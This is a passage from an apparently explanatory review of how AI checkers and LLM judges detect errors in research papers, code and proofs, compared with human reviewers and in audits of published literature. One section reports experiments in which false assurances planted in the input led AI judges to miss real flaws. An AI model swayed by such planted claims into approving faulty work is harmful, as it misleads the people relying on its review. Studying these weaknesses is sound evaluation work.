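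In other cases, the judge noticed the problem but misjudged how serious it was. Gonzalez and colleagues also let the judges write critiques, and report that these frequently described substantial flaws while the scores remained passing or too generous. They base this on reading the critiques and did not measure how often it happened. A reader can catch this kind of mistake by reading the caveats and ignoring the verdict, but that won't help when the judge never found the error, as happened in Ribes and colleagues' test when the lists of cells left out the altered one.

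*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses a clearer test of severity in its prompt, based on whether a confirmed problem is a reliable reason to reject the answer. A local mistake is minor if the solution corrects it, never uses it, or still contains a complete valid argument without it. It is substantial if the only complete argument depends on it. By this test, the multiplication error in the black plastic paper was substantial only for the comparison with the reference dose, so a checker that calls an error minor has to specify which conclusion that rating applies to.

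### Possible causes of wrongful approval

The best-tested explanation is that models accept what a document asserts. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to find security flaws in 916 pairs of functions, each pair consisting of a vulnerable version and a repaired one. Some prompts included notes from a program that analyses code. A false assurance stated that a missing safety check was present, and a false warning stated that an existing check was missing. Liu and Gao compared each with true notes about the same operations to separate the effect of false information from the effect of including notes at all.

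False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False warnings never significantly lowered accuracy, and often raised it, because they prompted the model to search for the check, which it found. Assurances don't prompt a similar search. When Liu and Gao repeated the comparison on seven new models, assurances again had more influence than warnings.

Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. The best instruction, which presented the assurances as claims to verify, seemed to work at first but failed on new data. Checking each note in a separate call, and then showing the model which notes were false, raised accuracy by 12 points for one model. The gain for a second model was half as large and could have been due to chance.

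In a smaller test in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a false line stating that an outdated clause was still in force cut one model's detection rate from 41% to 7% but hardly affected another's. The test covered only nine clauses, too few for the researchers to draw a conclusion.

These experiments give reason to worry that phrases in papers such as "after correcting for body weight" could also mislead a model, since they imply that a step was done correctly. But the experiments tested notes from a tool and a line about legal status, and a model may give less weight to an author's own prose. The evidence is mixed for code comments, which are closer to an author's prose. Liu and Gao cite one study in which false safety claims in comments led AI detectors to miss flaws, and another in which misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models.

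Judges may also approve wrong work because they read for plausibility and never do the calculation. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), cheap judges with a reference solution were as accurate as the best models at deciding whether each of 1,000 graded olympiad proofs should pass. An earlier study had found them about 10% behind. The researchers suggest that the reference solution spares the judge work it would otherwise have to do. This indirectly supports the idea that weaker judges approve proofs they haven't worked through, but it doesn't show what the judge did in any particular case.

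Impressive formatting seems to matter less. In the proof-grading test, two of the more lenient judges gave somewhat higher scores to proofs dense with mathematical notation, but notation density explained less than 3% of the variation in their scores. GPT-5.2 Pro did not score such proofs higher, yet it still passed 38% of the proofs that experts had failed.

Poor calculation doesn't seem to be the main problem either. In a preliminary experiment, Liu and Gao found only about ten errors in 1,257 statements that a DeepSeek model made while predicting the output of short programs. When the same model looked for security flaws, its statements about individual lines were nearly always right, but it overlooked things and drew the wrong conclusions. It judged 11 of 30 pairs correctly when given the analysis program's facts, but only five or six when given the same facts as a checklist of points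 to settle, because it called more functions safe after working through the list. Working through a checklist can therefore make a checker more likely to approve faulty work.

The task and the prompt must strongly affect how often a model approves wrong work. GPT-4.1 was among the judges of student feedback, none of which recognised more than 53.5% of the invalid comments, yet it called 95% of Panda's sound accounts faulty and was one of the models that rejected too much hardware code. Many people suspect that models approve too much because their training makes them agreeable, but a general tendency to agree would also have made Liu and Gao's models accept the false warnings, which they disputed much more often than the assurances. Jain and colleagues call the pattern "agreeableness bias", but they use the term for the difference between the two recognition rates and did not test its cause.

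Training can change how lenient a judge is. Ospanov and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on proofs with planted errors, which reduced its overgrading from 3.2 points to 0.3. This doesn't show that earlier training to be agreeable caused the original leniency.

Some models may also avoid pointing out errors that they don't accept. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), eight models acted as judges in court cases where a lawyer's material contained a planted error. They adopted the error in only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings, but openly corrected it in only 9%. When the prompt told them that correcting errors was part of their duty, the correction rate rose to 25%. Claude Opus 5's rate rose from 53% to 84%, while some models' rates didn't change. The models may have remembered the real cases instead of checking the record, so the low adoption rate is not evidence of careful checking. A user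 who wants to hear about errors should probably explicitly ask the model to point them out.

The last explanation is that the judge shares the author's misconception, which is most worrying when a model wrote the work. Models tend to miss the same errors. In the test of student feedback, about 26% of the invalid comments were missed by every one of the 14 judges. If each judge had missed 75% of them independently, only about 2% would have been missed by all 14. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. They also cite a verifier whose recognition of wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers got stronger.

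Shared misconceptions would produce these results, but so would errors that are hard to see, which stronger models may make more often. The evidence is also inconsistent on whether judges favour work from their own model or model family. Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no preference for proofs from a judge's own model family, while Petrov and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models may be worse at judging their own solutions. A more direct test would have each judge solve the problem before seeing the faulty answer. If a judge made the same mistake and then approved the answer, a shared misconception would be the likely cause.

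## AI checkers compared and combined with people

An AI checker that misses many errors may still find more than the person who would otherwise check the paper. It may also make that person less careful. Most comparisons test only the first possibility, because the people and the models review the same papers separately, without access to each other's reports.

### Fourteen errors in clinical papers

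In October 2026, Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California and colleagues posted a preprint comparing 15 language models with human peer reviewers. According to *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), a news report on the Russian science site N + 1, the models found between 53% and 99% of the methodological errors in papers on clinical studies, while the human reviewers found about 27%. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol at 94%. GPT-6 Luna found 86%.

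The test used two sets of papers with planted errors. The first came from a 2008 study in which 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal, each received the same three papers. The second consisted of randomised trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error. According to Geekweek Interia's *Koniec błędów w pracach medycznych?*, a Polish news report, Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors, and 99% in the newer papers. Models could have read about the older papers in training, but Opus 5.5 did at least as well on the newer ones, which it was unlikely to remember, so memory probably doesn't explain its score.

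The 27% comes from the 2008 reviewers. Rust and colleagues did not recruit new reviewers, and nobody reviewed the 2026 trials for comparison. The 2008 reviewers also didn't know the papers contained deliberate errors, so the models had an easier task if their prompts asked them to look for errors.

The models took 1.4 to 16.3 minutes per paper on average. The human reviewers spent just under two hours, according to figures in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review of experiments on peer review.

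Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, graded the reviews against a fixed answer key without knowing who had written them. Both graders and the winning model come from Anthropic. Zubeldia and colleagues found no sign that AI judges favoured their own company's models in a similar task, and an answer key leaves less room for favouritism.

The larger gap in the evidence is that Гоменюк gives no figure for false alarms. Trials tend to go wrong in familiar ways, so a model that lists every standard objection to a trial will catch many planted errors but also flag sound papers. One of the models Thelwall tested flagged nearly every ordinary article. A detection rate of 99% doesn't rule out that Opus 5.5 behaved like this, though nothing suggests it did.

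With the earlier illustrative inputs (a 30% prior chance of an error and a 5% false-alarm rate), a pass from an AI checker that finds 96% of errors would lower the chance of an error to 2%. A pass from a reviewer who finds 27% would lower it only to 25%. If the AI checker's false-alarm rate were 50% instead, its pass would still lower the chance to 3%, but half of the authors whose papers were sound would receive a list of serious objections.

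These numbers apply to methodological errors. The examples in the news reports are biased allocation of patients to groups and problems with how a trial assessed its treatment effect or with its ethical approval. A checker can object to all of these without recomputing a value, so the 99% is weak evidence of whether Opus 5.5 would notice a reference dose that was too low by a factor of ten. The best evidence for that still comes from the tests with planted numerical errors, which used older models.

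The result suggests that models have improved at judging trial reports. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT (2025)* tested models on CONSORT, a checklist of what a report of a randomised trial should contain. The models could recognise items that a paper reported well but could not reliably detect omissions or methodological flaws. In 2026, Litvak's systems also missed omissions in psychology papers. A missing item in a clinical trial report may be easier for a model to detect than an unstated exclusion in a calculation, because no standard list specifies what a calculation should include.

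### How many errors peer reviewers find

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) shows how far a favourable report from a human reviewer can be trusted. The researchers put nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three papers. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third (29% to 33%). The overall figure of 27% may be lower because it includes the minor errors.

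Reviewers differed widely in how many major errors they found. According to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, nearly a quarter of them found one or none. Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned some reviewers to a face-to-face course or a self-taught package, and both had only small effects on the number of errors found.

Reviewers most often detected biased randomisation, a flaw that can undermine a whole trial. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had found it, compared with less than 40% of those who didn't reject. So a favourable review often came from someone who had missed the flaw, and it could falsely reassure an editor just as a clean report from an AI checker can falsely reassure its user.

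Other studies also found low detection rates among reviewers. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites an experiment in which 68% of reviewers did not realise that the results in an invented manuscript failed to support its conclusions. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in real trial reports.

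Counting errors probably understates what reviewers can do, though. In an earlier BMJ experiment, the journal's editor put eight errors into a paper and sent it to 300 reviewers, none of whom found more than five. One reviewer later explained in a letter to Times Higher Education that he had called the paper unpublishable, listed three of its fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted. He scored at most three out of eight, but an editor who followed his advice would have rejected the paper. A model need not stop after three, so a count of errors favours it.

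Journals normally ask more than one reviewer. If three reviewers each found 29% of the major errors independently, together they would find 64%. The real figure is probably lower, because reviewers often notice the same flaws. Both figures are well below 96%, so the best models seem to beat a typical panel of reviewers at finding methodological errors of this kind.

No similar comparison is available for calculations. Reviewers who miss biased randomisation may be just as unlikely to multiply 60 by 7,000, but an accountant or statistician hired to check the numbers presumably would. Outperforming peer reviewers is therefore a low standard for an AI checker if the person using it could hire a specialist instead.

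### Better reviews and better checks

Some comparisons measure the quality of a review instead of the errors it finds. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid human experts that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI review ranked above the human one in 87% to 100% of pairs. This is strong evidence that AI reviews can be more useful to an editor or author, especially given how good the human reviews were. But a review can be clear, detailed and constructive even if the reviewer hasn't recalculated anything.

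Earlier comparisons of AI and human reviews disagree. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 BMJ Open articles in which the human reviews raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal in which two editors, who did not know which reviews were AI-generated, rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

Models can also match people on narrower tasks. A review on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on preprints, describes a study in which models checked whether 52 life-science papers reported practices such as randomisation, blinding and the choice of sample size. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, was right about 90% of the time, compared with about 86% for a single human reviewer. The study didn't test a person and a model working together, which is how most people would use a checker.

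James Zou of Stanford and his collaborators studied people working with AI in a randomised experiment that provided AI assistance on about 20,000 peer reviews. Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* reports that the experiment aimed to measure the effect on review quality, rather than count errors. Zou says that AI is strongest on objective inconsistencies and technical problems, and weaker on a paper's novelty or significance. If so, it would be sensible to give the model the checks that people find tedious, though whether people would then still do their own part carefully is a separate question.

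### Research teams with and without ChatGPT

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, accepted by the journal *PNAS*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) compared people working with and without AI. They randomly assigned 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, to 103 teams at seven events in 2024. Each team had seven hours with a published social science paper, its data and its code.

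The teams first tried to reproduce a few of the paper's main results by running the original code on the original data. They then looked for coding errors and proposed additional statistical tests. The organisers had chosen papers with coding errors that they knew about but had not made public. An error counted as major if it could in theory affect the paper's claims, for instance by changing one of the main variables.

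Some teams could not use AI, and others could use ChatGPT however they liked. People in the AI-led teams had to work entirely through ChatGPT. They uploaded the files and passed on its instructions, but could not read the paper or look at the code or data themselves.

| Type of team | Teams | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
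| Human-only | 33 | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| AI-assisted | 35 | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| AI-led | 35 | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

The human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors as the AI-assisted teams, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain (p = 0.006). The differences in minor errors could easily be due to chance. Access to ChatGPT also didn't make teams significantly faster or more likely to reproduce the results.

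Nearly all the human-only and AI-assisted teams reproduced the published numbers from code with known errors. A successful reproduction shows that the code produces the numbers in the paper, but not that the code does the right calculation. Someone who reads "the results reproduce" as "the results are correct" may be falsely reassured even when no AI is involved.

Many of the AI-led teams found no errors at all, and would therefore have reported faulty work as sound. Overall, the AI-led teams found a significantly smaller share of the known errors than either of the other groups, but Brodeur and colleagues found no evidence that they raised more false objections.

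The experiment used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. The AI-led teams also had to exchange files and code with the models through a chat window, whereas current agents can run the code themselves. Brodeur and colleagues describe the 37% as probably a lower bound on what an autonomous system could do. The result for AI-led teams is therefore a poor guide to current systems. The result for AI-assisted teams may stay relevant longer if it reflects how people behave when help is available, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

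### Why the assisted teams found fewer major errors

The obvious explanation is over-reliance. A team that asks ChatGPT to check the code and gets back a plausible list of small problems may not read the code closely itself. This fits the results, since most of the errors the AI-assisted teams found were minor, while most of those the human-only teams found were major. The gap also seemed widest for errors in the regression analysis (the main statistical model), where finding a mistake often requires understanding what the model is meant to estimate. The two groups were practically equal on errors in preparing the data.

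Other findings fit less well with the idea that relying on ChatGPT made teams miss errors. Among the AI-assisted teams, lighter users found fewer errors than heavier users, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The advantage of working without AI was also concentrated in teams that used the statistical program Stata. Those human-only teams found significantly more major errors than all the other groups, including human-only teams that used R. The gap may therefore depend partly on the particular papers or on the skills of the people who chose Stata.

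Writing prompts and correcting ChatGPT's mistakes also take time that a team could have spent reading code. In focus groups the following year, AI-assisted participants said that ChatGPT had sped up their work, which doesn't match the measured times. They said that they had given it small jobs, such as writing routine code, while keeping control of the overall analysis, and that finding subtle errors still took human expertise. The participants already knew the experiment's main results, which may have influenced what they remembered.

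Participants were unpaid and became co-authors of the paper however well their team did. Someone whose own reputation was at stake might check ChatGPT's work more carefully, or might be more relieved to hear that everything was fine.

### What happens after a clean report

The experiment measured the effect of having ChatGPT available for a whole day's work. To test false reassurance directly, researchers would give people the same faulty document, show only some of them a false AI report of no errors, and count the errors each group found. They would also record how long people looked and whether they opened the sources. Neither the clinical study nor the reproduction experiment did this. Brodeur and colleagues cite wider research in which people making decisions with AI often do no better than AI alone, and sometimes do worse because they trust it too much or too little. This research makes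 a false reassurance effect plausible when people check calculations, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be.

Some arithmetic shows when such an effect would matter. Suppose a document contains one serious error. The checker has a chance c of finding it, and a person working alone has a chance h. If the checker finds nothing, the person looks too, but perhaps less carefully, with a chance r of finding the error. If people act on every correct flag, then:

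chance that the checker or the person finds the error = c + (1 − c) × r

The table uses an h of 30%, close to the rate for major errors in the BMJ papers. It assumes that the errors the checker misses are no harder for people to find than other errors.

| Checker's chance of finding the error | Person looks as carefully as before | Person stops looking after a pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12% | 38% | 12% |
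| 30% | 51% | 30% |
| 80% | 86% | 80% |

With the weakest checker, a person who completely trusts a pass does much worse than the 30% they would have managed alone. Even with partial trust, the pair finds fewer errors than the person would have found alone if the person's own chance of finding an error falls from 30% to below about 20%. With the strongest checker, complete trust lowers the detection rate by only six percentage points, and the pair still does far better than the person would alone. For coding errors, AI-led teams using ChatGPT in 2024 clearly did worse than human-only teams, finding about one major error for every seven the human-only teams found.

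Relying on an AI checker can improve detection of some errors and reduce detection of others. GPT-5.5 found 80% of the planted numerical errors in the astrophysics papers but only 22% of the false citations. If a careful reader would have caught half of the false citations by opening the cited sources, but skipped that step because GPT-5.5 had passed the paper, detection of false citations would fall from 50% to 22%. The pass would still be good evidence that the paper's numbers agreed with one another.

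## Audits of the published literature and use by authors

Someone who runs a checker on a paper usually doesn't know what errors the paper contains, and neither do researchers who audit the published literature. In these audits, researchers run the checker and experts then examine its flags. This shows how often the flags are right, including flags for previously unnoticed errors. It seldom shows how many errors the checker missed, because experts would have to check the papers that passed just as thoroughly.

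Authors who use an AI system to check their own drafts face the same problem. They can often judge an objection to their own work quickly, but they don't know which errors the system missed.

### Five flags in a few dozen papers

In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, the mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in his areas of research. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed all five. Some of the flags were counterexamples to theorems as stated. If the AI shows why a lemma fails for n = 2, he can verify that in minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

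Five correct flags out of five is a small sample. A checker whose flags were right only 60% of the time would get all five right about 8% of the time. Even if its flags were always right, the papers that passed could contain few errors or many. The table assumes he checked 40 papers, so 35 passed.

| Share of faulty papers that the checker catches | Faulty papers among all 40 | Faulty papers among the 35 that passed |
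| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 5 | almost none |
| 60% | 8 | 3 (10%) |
| 25% | 20 | 15 (43%) |

Precision is 100% in every row because it depends only on the five flagged papers. Castillo-Ramirez writes that he doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed, so his results can't show which row is closest to the truth.

The top row is plausible for the newest models. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested AI checkers on research that evaluates public policies. On a set of tests with one error each, they report that detection rose from around 30% with the first reasoning models to 99% with Codex 5.6 Sol in July 2026. Castillo-Ramirez used ChatGPT 5.6 Sol on at least one of his papers, but a detection rate for policy research may not apply to proofs in abstract algebra.

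ChatGPT flagged a mistake in the proof of Theorem 17 of a 2023 paper that Castillo-Ramirez co-wrote. His co-author had already noticed the mistake a few months earlier. ChatGPT also said the theorem still seemed to hold once the mistake was corrected, which Castillo-Ramirez writes gave him "some peace of mind". He could verify the mistake by looking at the faulty step, but the reassurance about the theorem is harder to verify, and its value depends on how likely ChatGPT was to notice if the theorem were false.

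Correctly pointing out one error can also draw attention away from a worse one nearby. A mathematician posting as theHigherGeometer (2026) received a note with a valid counterexample to a lemma in one of his papers, and suspected that the sender had used AI. The lemma turned out to be unnecessary for its section's main theorem. The note did not mention an incorrect description, earlier in the paper, of a key definition on which all the later results depended. The journal's referee had apparently missed that error too.

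### A GPT-5 audit of AI papers

The audit by Bianchi and colleagues is much larger and includes a separate test of detection. They sampled 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and the journal TMLR. They used one call to GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions between text and tables. They used another call to re-examine each reported mistake, discard those judged false, and mark any that could change a result or mislead a typical reader as potentially substantive. The process cost less than $0.50 per paper.

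The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, with an average of 4.7 per paper. About 27% of the papers had a flagged mistake that was potentially substantive. The other 73%, roughly 1,820 papers, would count as passes.

Bianchi and colleagues, who built the checker, also served as the experts who measured its precision. They drew 60 papers at random from those with at least one potentially substantive flag, divided them among themselves, and confirmed 263 of the 316 flags in these papers, a precision of 83.2%. They examined only what the checker had flagged, so they checked none of the 1,820 passes.

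Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the human reviewers judged 86 (33%) to be substantive. The share across all the papers is probably lower, since the sample included only papers with a potentially substantive flag. One of the 86 invalidated three of a paper's four main theoretical results. The proof relied on a probability density for the policy's actions, which doesn't exist when the policy always chooses a single action. Another paper overstated the size of a dataset by a factor of 100. The checker had no search tool, so the true size must have come from its training.

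The checker also rated 24 of these 86 substantive mistakes as minor, so a reader who looked only at the flags marked as substantive would have missed them. In one, an author had swapped a logarithm and an integral while deriving the function that the whole method was meant to optimise.

Most false flags came from unusual notation or from errors in converting the PDF to text. One paper gave a correct convergence rate of 1/√n, but the conversion dropped the square root and the checker flagged the resulting 1/n. Bianchi and colleagues found these false flags fairly easy to recognise from the checker's explanation.

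To estimate how many errors the checker detects, the researchers made three copies of each of five papers they had written or co-written and planted six mistakes in every copy. Over three runs, the checker found an average of 60% of the 90 mistakes. It did best on mathematics (67%) and worst on cross-references (54%), but there were so few mistakes of each type that these differences may be due to chance.

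If the 60% also applied to real substantive mistakes, the checker would find a paper's only such mistake and rate it as substantive about 43% of the time, since it rated only 62 of the 86 as substantive. With the earlier illustrative inputs (a 30% prior chance of a serious error and a 5% false-alarm rate), a pass would then lower the chance of a serious error only to 20%.

The two rates can also be used to estimate roughly how many mistakes remain in the literature. If both held for all 2,500 papers, an average paper would contain about 6.5 mistakes, of which the checker would find 3.9 and miss 2.6. If mistakes fell at random and every paper were equally prone to them, the number missed would be unrelated to the number found, so even a paper with no flags would contain 2.6 missed mistakes on average. Careful authors presumably make fewer mistakes, so the true figure for such papers is probably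 lower. But chance alone would leave about 24 papers without a flag, and the actual number was 19, so chance may be the only reason those papers had none.

The checker proposed fixes for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes, and human reviewers accepted 157 of them. An author who applied all 207 would have made a wrong or inadequate change about a quarter of the time, and the paper would then have looked checked and corrected.

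A larger audit in economics relied on running code. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) used a workflow that tried to reproduce the original calculations from the data and code behind 4,452 articles in five journals. It flagged discrepancies with the published findings in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%). This figure counts articles with a flagged discrepancy, and a discrepancy can matter much less than an error in a main result. An article with no flagged discrepancy may still be wrong.

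### The dispute over 872 astrophysics errors

In November 2026 a project by Casey Handmer, a physicist and entrepreneur, reported using Claude Opus 5.5 to find 872 "major errors" in published astrophysics papers. The announcement on X described an index of about 150,000 papers and an audit of 50,000. *In defense of astrophysics*, by the computer scientist Durrett (2026), objected that the project had read far fewer papers closely and that many of the supposed errors were the AI's own mistakes.

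Claude read 659 papers in detail, the 200 most cited and 459 that the project added later. All 872 errors came from these, an average of 1.3 per paper. The rest of the 50,269 papers received only a shallow screening for retractions, copied text, traces of chatbot output, stock paper-mill language, and leftover notes such as "TODO".

That screening found very little wrong, but it could not show whether the papers' calculations were right. It would have passed the black plastic paper, because it looked for chatbot phrases and copied text, and that paper's error was in multiplying 60 by 7,000. A reader told that the project had audited 50,000 papers and found errors in a few hundred might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the rest were sound.

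Paul Torrey, a University of Virginia astronomer who works with Durrett, looked at a few of the flags on papers he knew. The first flag on the list concerned a 2015 paper on how a galaxy's mass relates to its heavy-element content. The paper reported that its simulations matched observations of how this relation changed over time. Claude flagged the match as dependent on mixing different calibrations, which are ways of converting a galaxy's observed light into an estimate of its heavy elements.

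Torrey thought the paper's claim of a match was perhaps generous, but that it was supported by evidence and was not an error. He also found the project's corrected claim barely readable and objected that it relied on a single calibration, which astronomers generally avoid doing because individual calibrations are known to be uncertain. Torrey co-wrote one of the papers that the project marked as critical of the 2015 claim, so he had no obvious reason to defend it.

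Durrett also discusses the fourth flag, on a 2018 paper about modelling supernovae in simulated galaxies. The paper claims that its method for distributing an explosion's momentum to the surrounding gas conserves momentum exactly. Claude objected that applying a boost separately to each neighbouring parcel of gas breaks this. Someone could settle that objection by adding up the momentum before and after a simulated explosion, but whether "match" was too generous a word in the 2015 paper is a matter of judgement. Bianchi and colleagues told their checker to ignore such matters, which probably helped its precision, so their 83.2% is a poor guide to how many of the 872 flags are right.

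Torrey's review doesn't give a precision for the project either. He looked at a few flags on papers he happened to know. Finding a few mistakes near the top of a list doesn't show how common mistakes are further down. If astronomers judged 100 of the 872 flags, chosen at random, they could estimate the share that are real errors to within about ten percentage points. Handmer does not seem to have published a reply to Durrett.

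Durrett also complained that experts were spending their time correcting the AI's errors instead of the AI correcting theirs. Castillo-Ramirez chose papers in his own field and checked every flag himself before reporting. By contrast, the astrophysics project published its list first, which left the checking to the people whose work it criticised, or to their colleagues.

Economists had a similar dispute shortly before the US midterm elections in November 2026. *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar, 2026) describes an anonymous audit of papers by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, who study inequality. Two AI agents, one based on Claude and the other on ChatGPT, tried to replicate the analyses, and a third checked the results. The audit listed several problems but came with no data or code, so nobody could check it. After the economist Tyler Cowen linked to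 it, Zucman called its promotion a hit job. If auditors publish their recalculated values with the inputs and code, both sides can look at the same numbers.

### Authors who checked their own drafts

Authors have good reason to check possible errors flagged in their own unpublished work and are usually well placed to do so. Google gave its Paper Assistant Tool, the multi-agent reviewer that found 26 of 29 admitted errors in the SPOT test, to authors submitting to two computer science conferences. The pilot for the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) ran in November 2025, and the one for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ran in January 2026. Jayaram and colleagues report that the tool reviewed more than 4,700 submissions once each. Only the authors saw the results.

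The STOC version focused on proofs, while the ICML version also commented on experiments. The table gives the percentage of survey respondents who agreed with each statement.

| Statement | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I would use the tool again | 97 | 92.1 |
| The feedback was very or mostly helpful | 92.7 | 90.7 |
| It made the paper clearer or more readable | 85.1 | 87.0 |
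| The feedback was mostly or all grounded (factual) | 55.8 | 64.8 |
| It identified substantive gaps in the theory | 11.6 | 35.4 |
| It led me to run new experiments | not reported | 31 |

A substantive gap meant a significant problem in a theoretical result that took more than an hour to fix. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports the 35.4% only for respondents whose papers had theoretical results, and the 31% only for those whose papers had experiments. The figures therefore don't show that the tool found a serious gap in a third of all ICML papers.

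Some of the gaps were severe. One team wrote that the tool found "an embarrassingly simple bug" they had overlooked for months, and that fixing it meant adding or changing seven or eight pages. Jayaram and colleagues think the ICML figure is higher because authors there may prove their results less rigorously than at STOC, a theory conference. The two versions of the tool also differed, so differences between the papers may not explain the whole difference in the figures.

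The respondents may not be typical. The STOC pilot was optional, as Woodruff explained when inviting authors to take part in *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC*. The two surveys drew 857 responses, fewer than one for every five submissions that the tool reviewed. Authors who had just avoided publishing a false theorem probably had more reason to respond than authors who received unhelpful comments. Google's researchers built the tool, ran the survey and reported the results, though ICML's program chairs co-wrote *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues).

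About 44% of the STOC respondents and 35% of the ICML respondents did not find the feedback mostly factual. These are the least flattering answers in the survey, and so perhaps the most believable. They don't show what share of flags were false, because the survey asked only for an overall impression. Authors complained of mistaken dates, misread PDFs and false claims that a proof was wrong. Yet more than 90% found the feedback helpful, so many authors seem willing to sort through wrong objections to find a few good ones. This would be much harder for a reader who doesn't know the proof as well.

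The survey provides no direct evidence about papers that received no serious objection, but how often the tool found gaps in other papers affects how reassuring a clean report is. Suppose that every reported gap was real, and that the tool catches 89.7% of papers with such a gap, the share of errors it found in the SPOT test. About 6% of the ICML respondents with theoretical results who reported no gap would then still have had one, compared with 1.5% at STOC. If the tool catches only 55.2%, the rate for a single call in the same test, the figures rise to 44% and 11%. The lower rate may be closer, because the pilots used an older Gemini model than the SPOT test did. At either rate, a clean report is less reassuring at ICML, because the tool found gaps more often there, which suggests that more papers had them to begin with.

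A reader's check is also less informative if the author has already used the same checker. Suppose a draft has a 30% chance of containing one serious error, and the author runs a checker that catches 80% of such errors and fixes what it finds. This lowers the chance of an error in the published paper to 6%, but any error that remains is one the checker has already missed. In the cancer-model test, a round of checking missed 70% of the errors that another round had missed. If the reader's check did the same and raised false alarms on 5% of error-free papers, a clean report would lower the chance of an error only from 6% to about 4.5%. If the two checks were independent, it would fall to about 1%.

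Jayaram and colleagues are concerned that when authors use AI to remove obvious mistakes, a weak paper can look stronger than it is, and reviewers have to work harder to notice what is wrong with it. Sloppy arithmetic in a table has often been a useful sign that the rest of a paper needs a closer look.

These tools are spreading quickly. Authors at NeurIPS and ICLR have since had access to the Paper Assistant Tool. Buntz (2026), in *Google opens Deep Review AI tool to help researchers catch manuscript errors*, reports that Google released a public tool, Deep Review, in October 2026, after pilots on more than 15,000 manuscripts. It checks technical documents for mathematical errors, logical gaps and unsupported claims. Readers will increasingly be checking papers that their authors have already checked with such a tool, often without knowing which one.

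### GiveWell's trial

The charity evaluator GiveWell tried AI on its own research into health programmes, which helps direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It wanted critiques that might change its cost-effectiveness estimates. In each of six areas, one AI summarised recent academic literature, and another compared the summary with GiveWell's internal analysis. GiveWell instructed the model to generate 20 to 30 critiques, discard those the analysis already covered, and keep the best 15.

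GiveWell's researchers judged about 85% of the critiques either unlikely to affect the conclusion or based on a misunderstanding. The share of false flags may be lower, since a critique can be correct and still make no difference. The useful critiques included the question of whether untreated partners were reinfecting people treated for syphilis. Researchers spent about 75 minutes reviewing the output for each programme, which is roughly half an hour per useful critique if each output contained 15 critiques. They thought this worthwhile for programmes they had studied little, but not for well-studied ones such as bed nets.

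The AI's numerical estimates were worse than its questions. It often suggested, without any solid basis, that a problem could reduce cost-effectiveness by 15–25%, most likely because it couldn't work properly with models spread over several spreadsheets. The trial therefore didn't test whether AI can find a wrong formula in those spreadsheets. If none of the 15 critiques mentioned an arithmetic error, GiveWell would have had little reason to think the arithmetic was right.

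In its January 2026 write-up of the trial, GiveWell guessed that about 30% of critiques from newer models might be relevant. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem*, attributed the limitations to the workflow. Its author built a system in which separate agents each investigated one narrow question, another verified the citations, and another ran code on GiveWell's spreadsheet to calculate how much each critique would change the result. Two agents then debated the remaining critiques. For water chlorination, the only programme in the first phase, 28 of 31 critiques survived, and the reply compares this 90% with GiveWell's 15–30%.

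The two figures measure different things. GiveWell's researchers decided which of its critiques were useful, whereas AI agents decided which of the 31 to keep. The reply's author acknowledges that these filters may have been too lenient. Filters that approve most critiques would also produce a figure like 90%. A commenter pointed out that the choice of model may account for some of any improvement, because the new system used Claude and GiveWell's baseline had apparently used ChatGPT.

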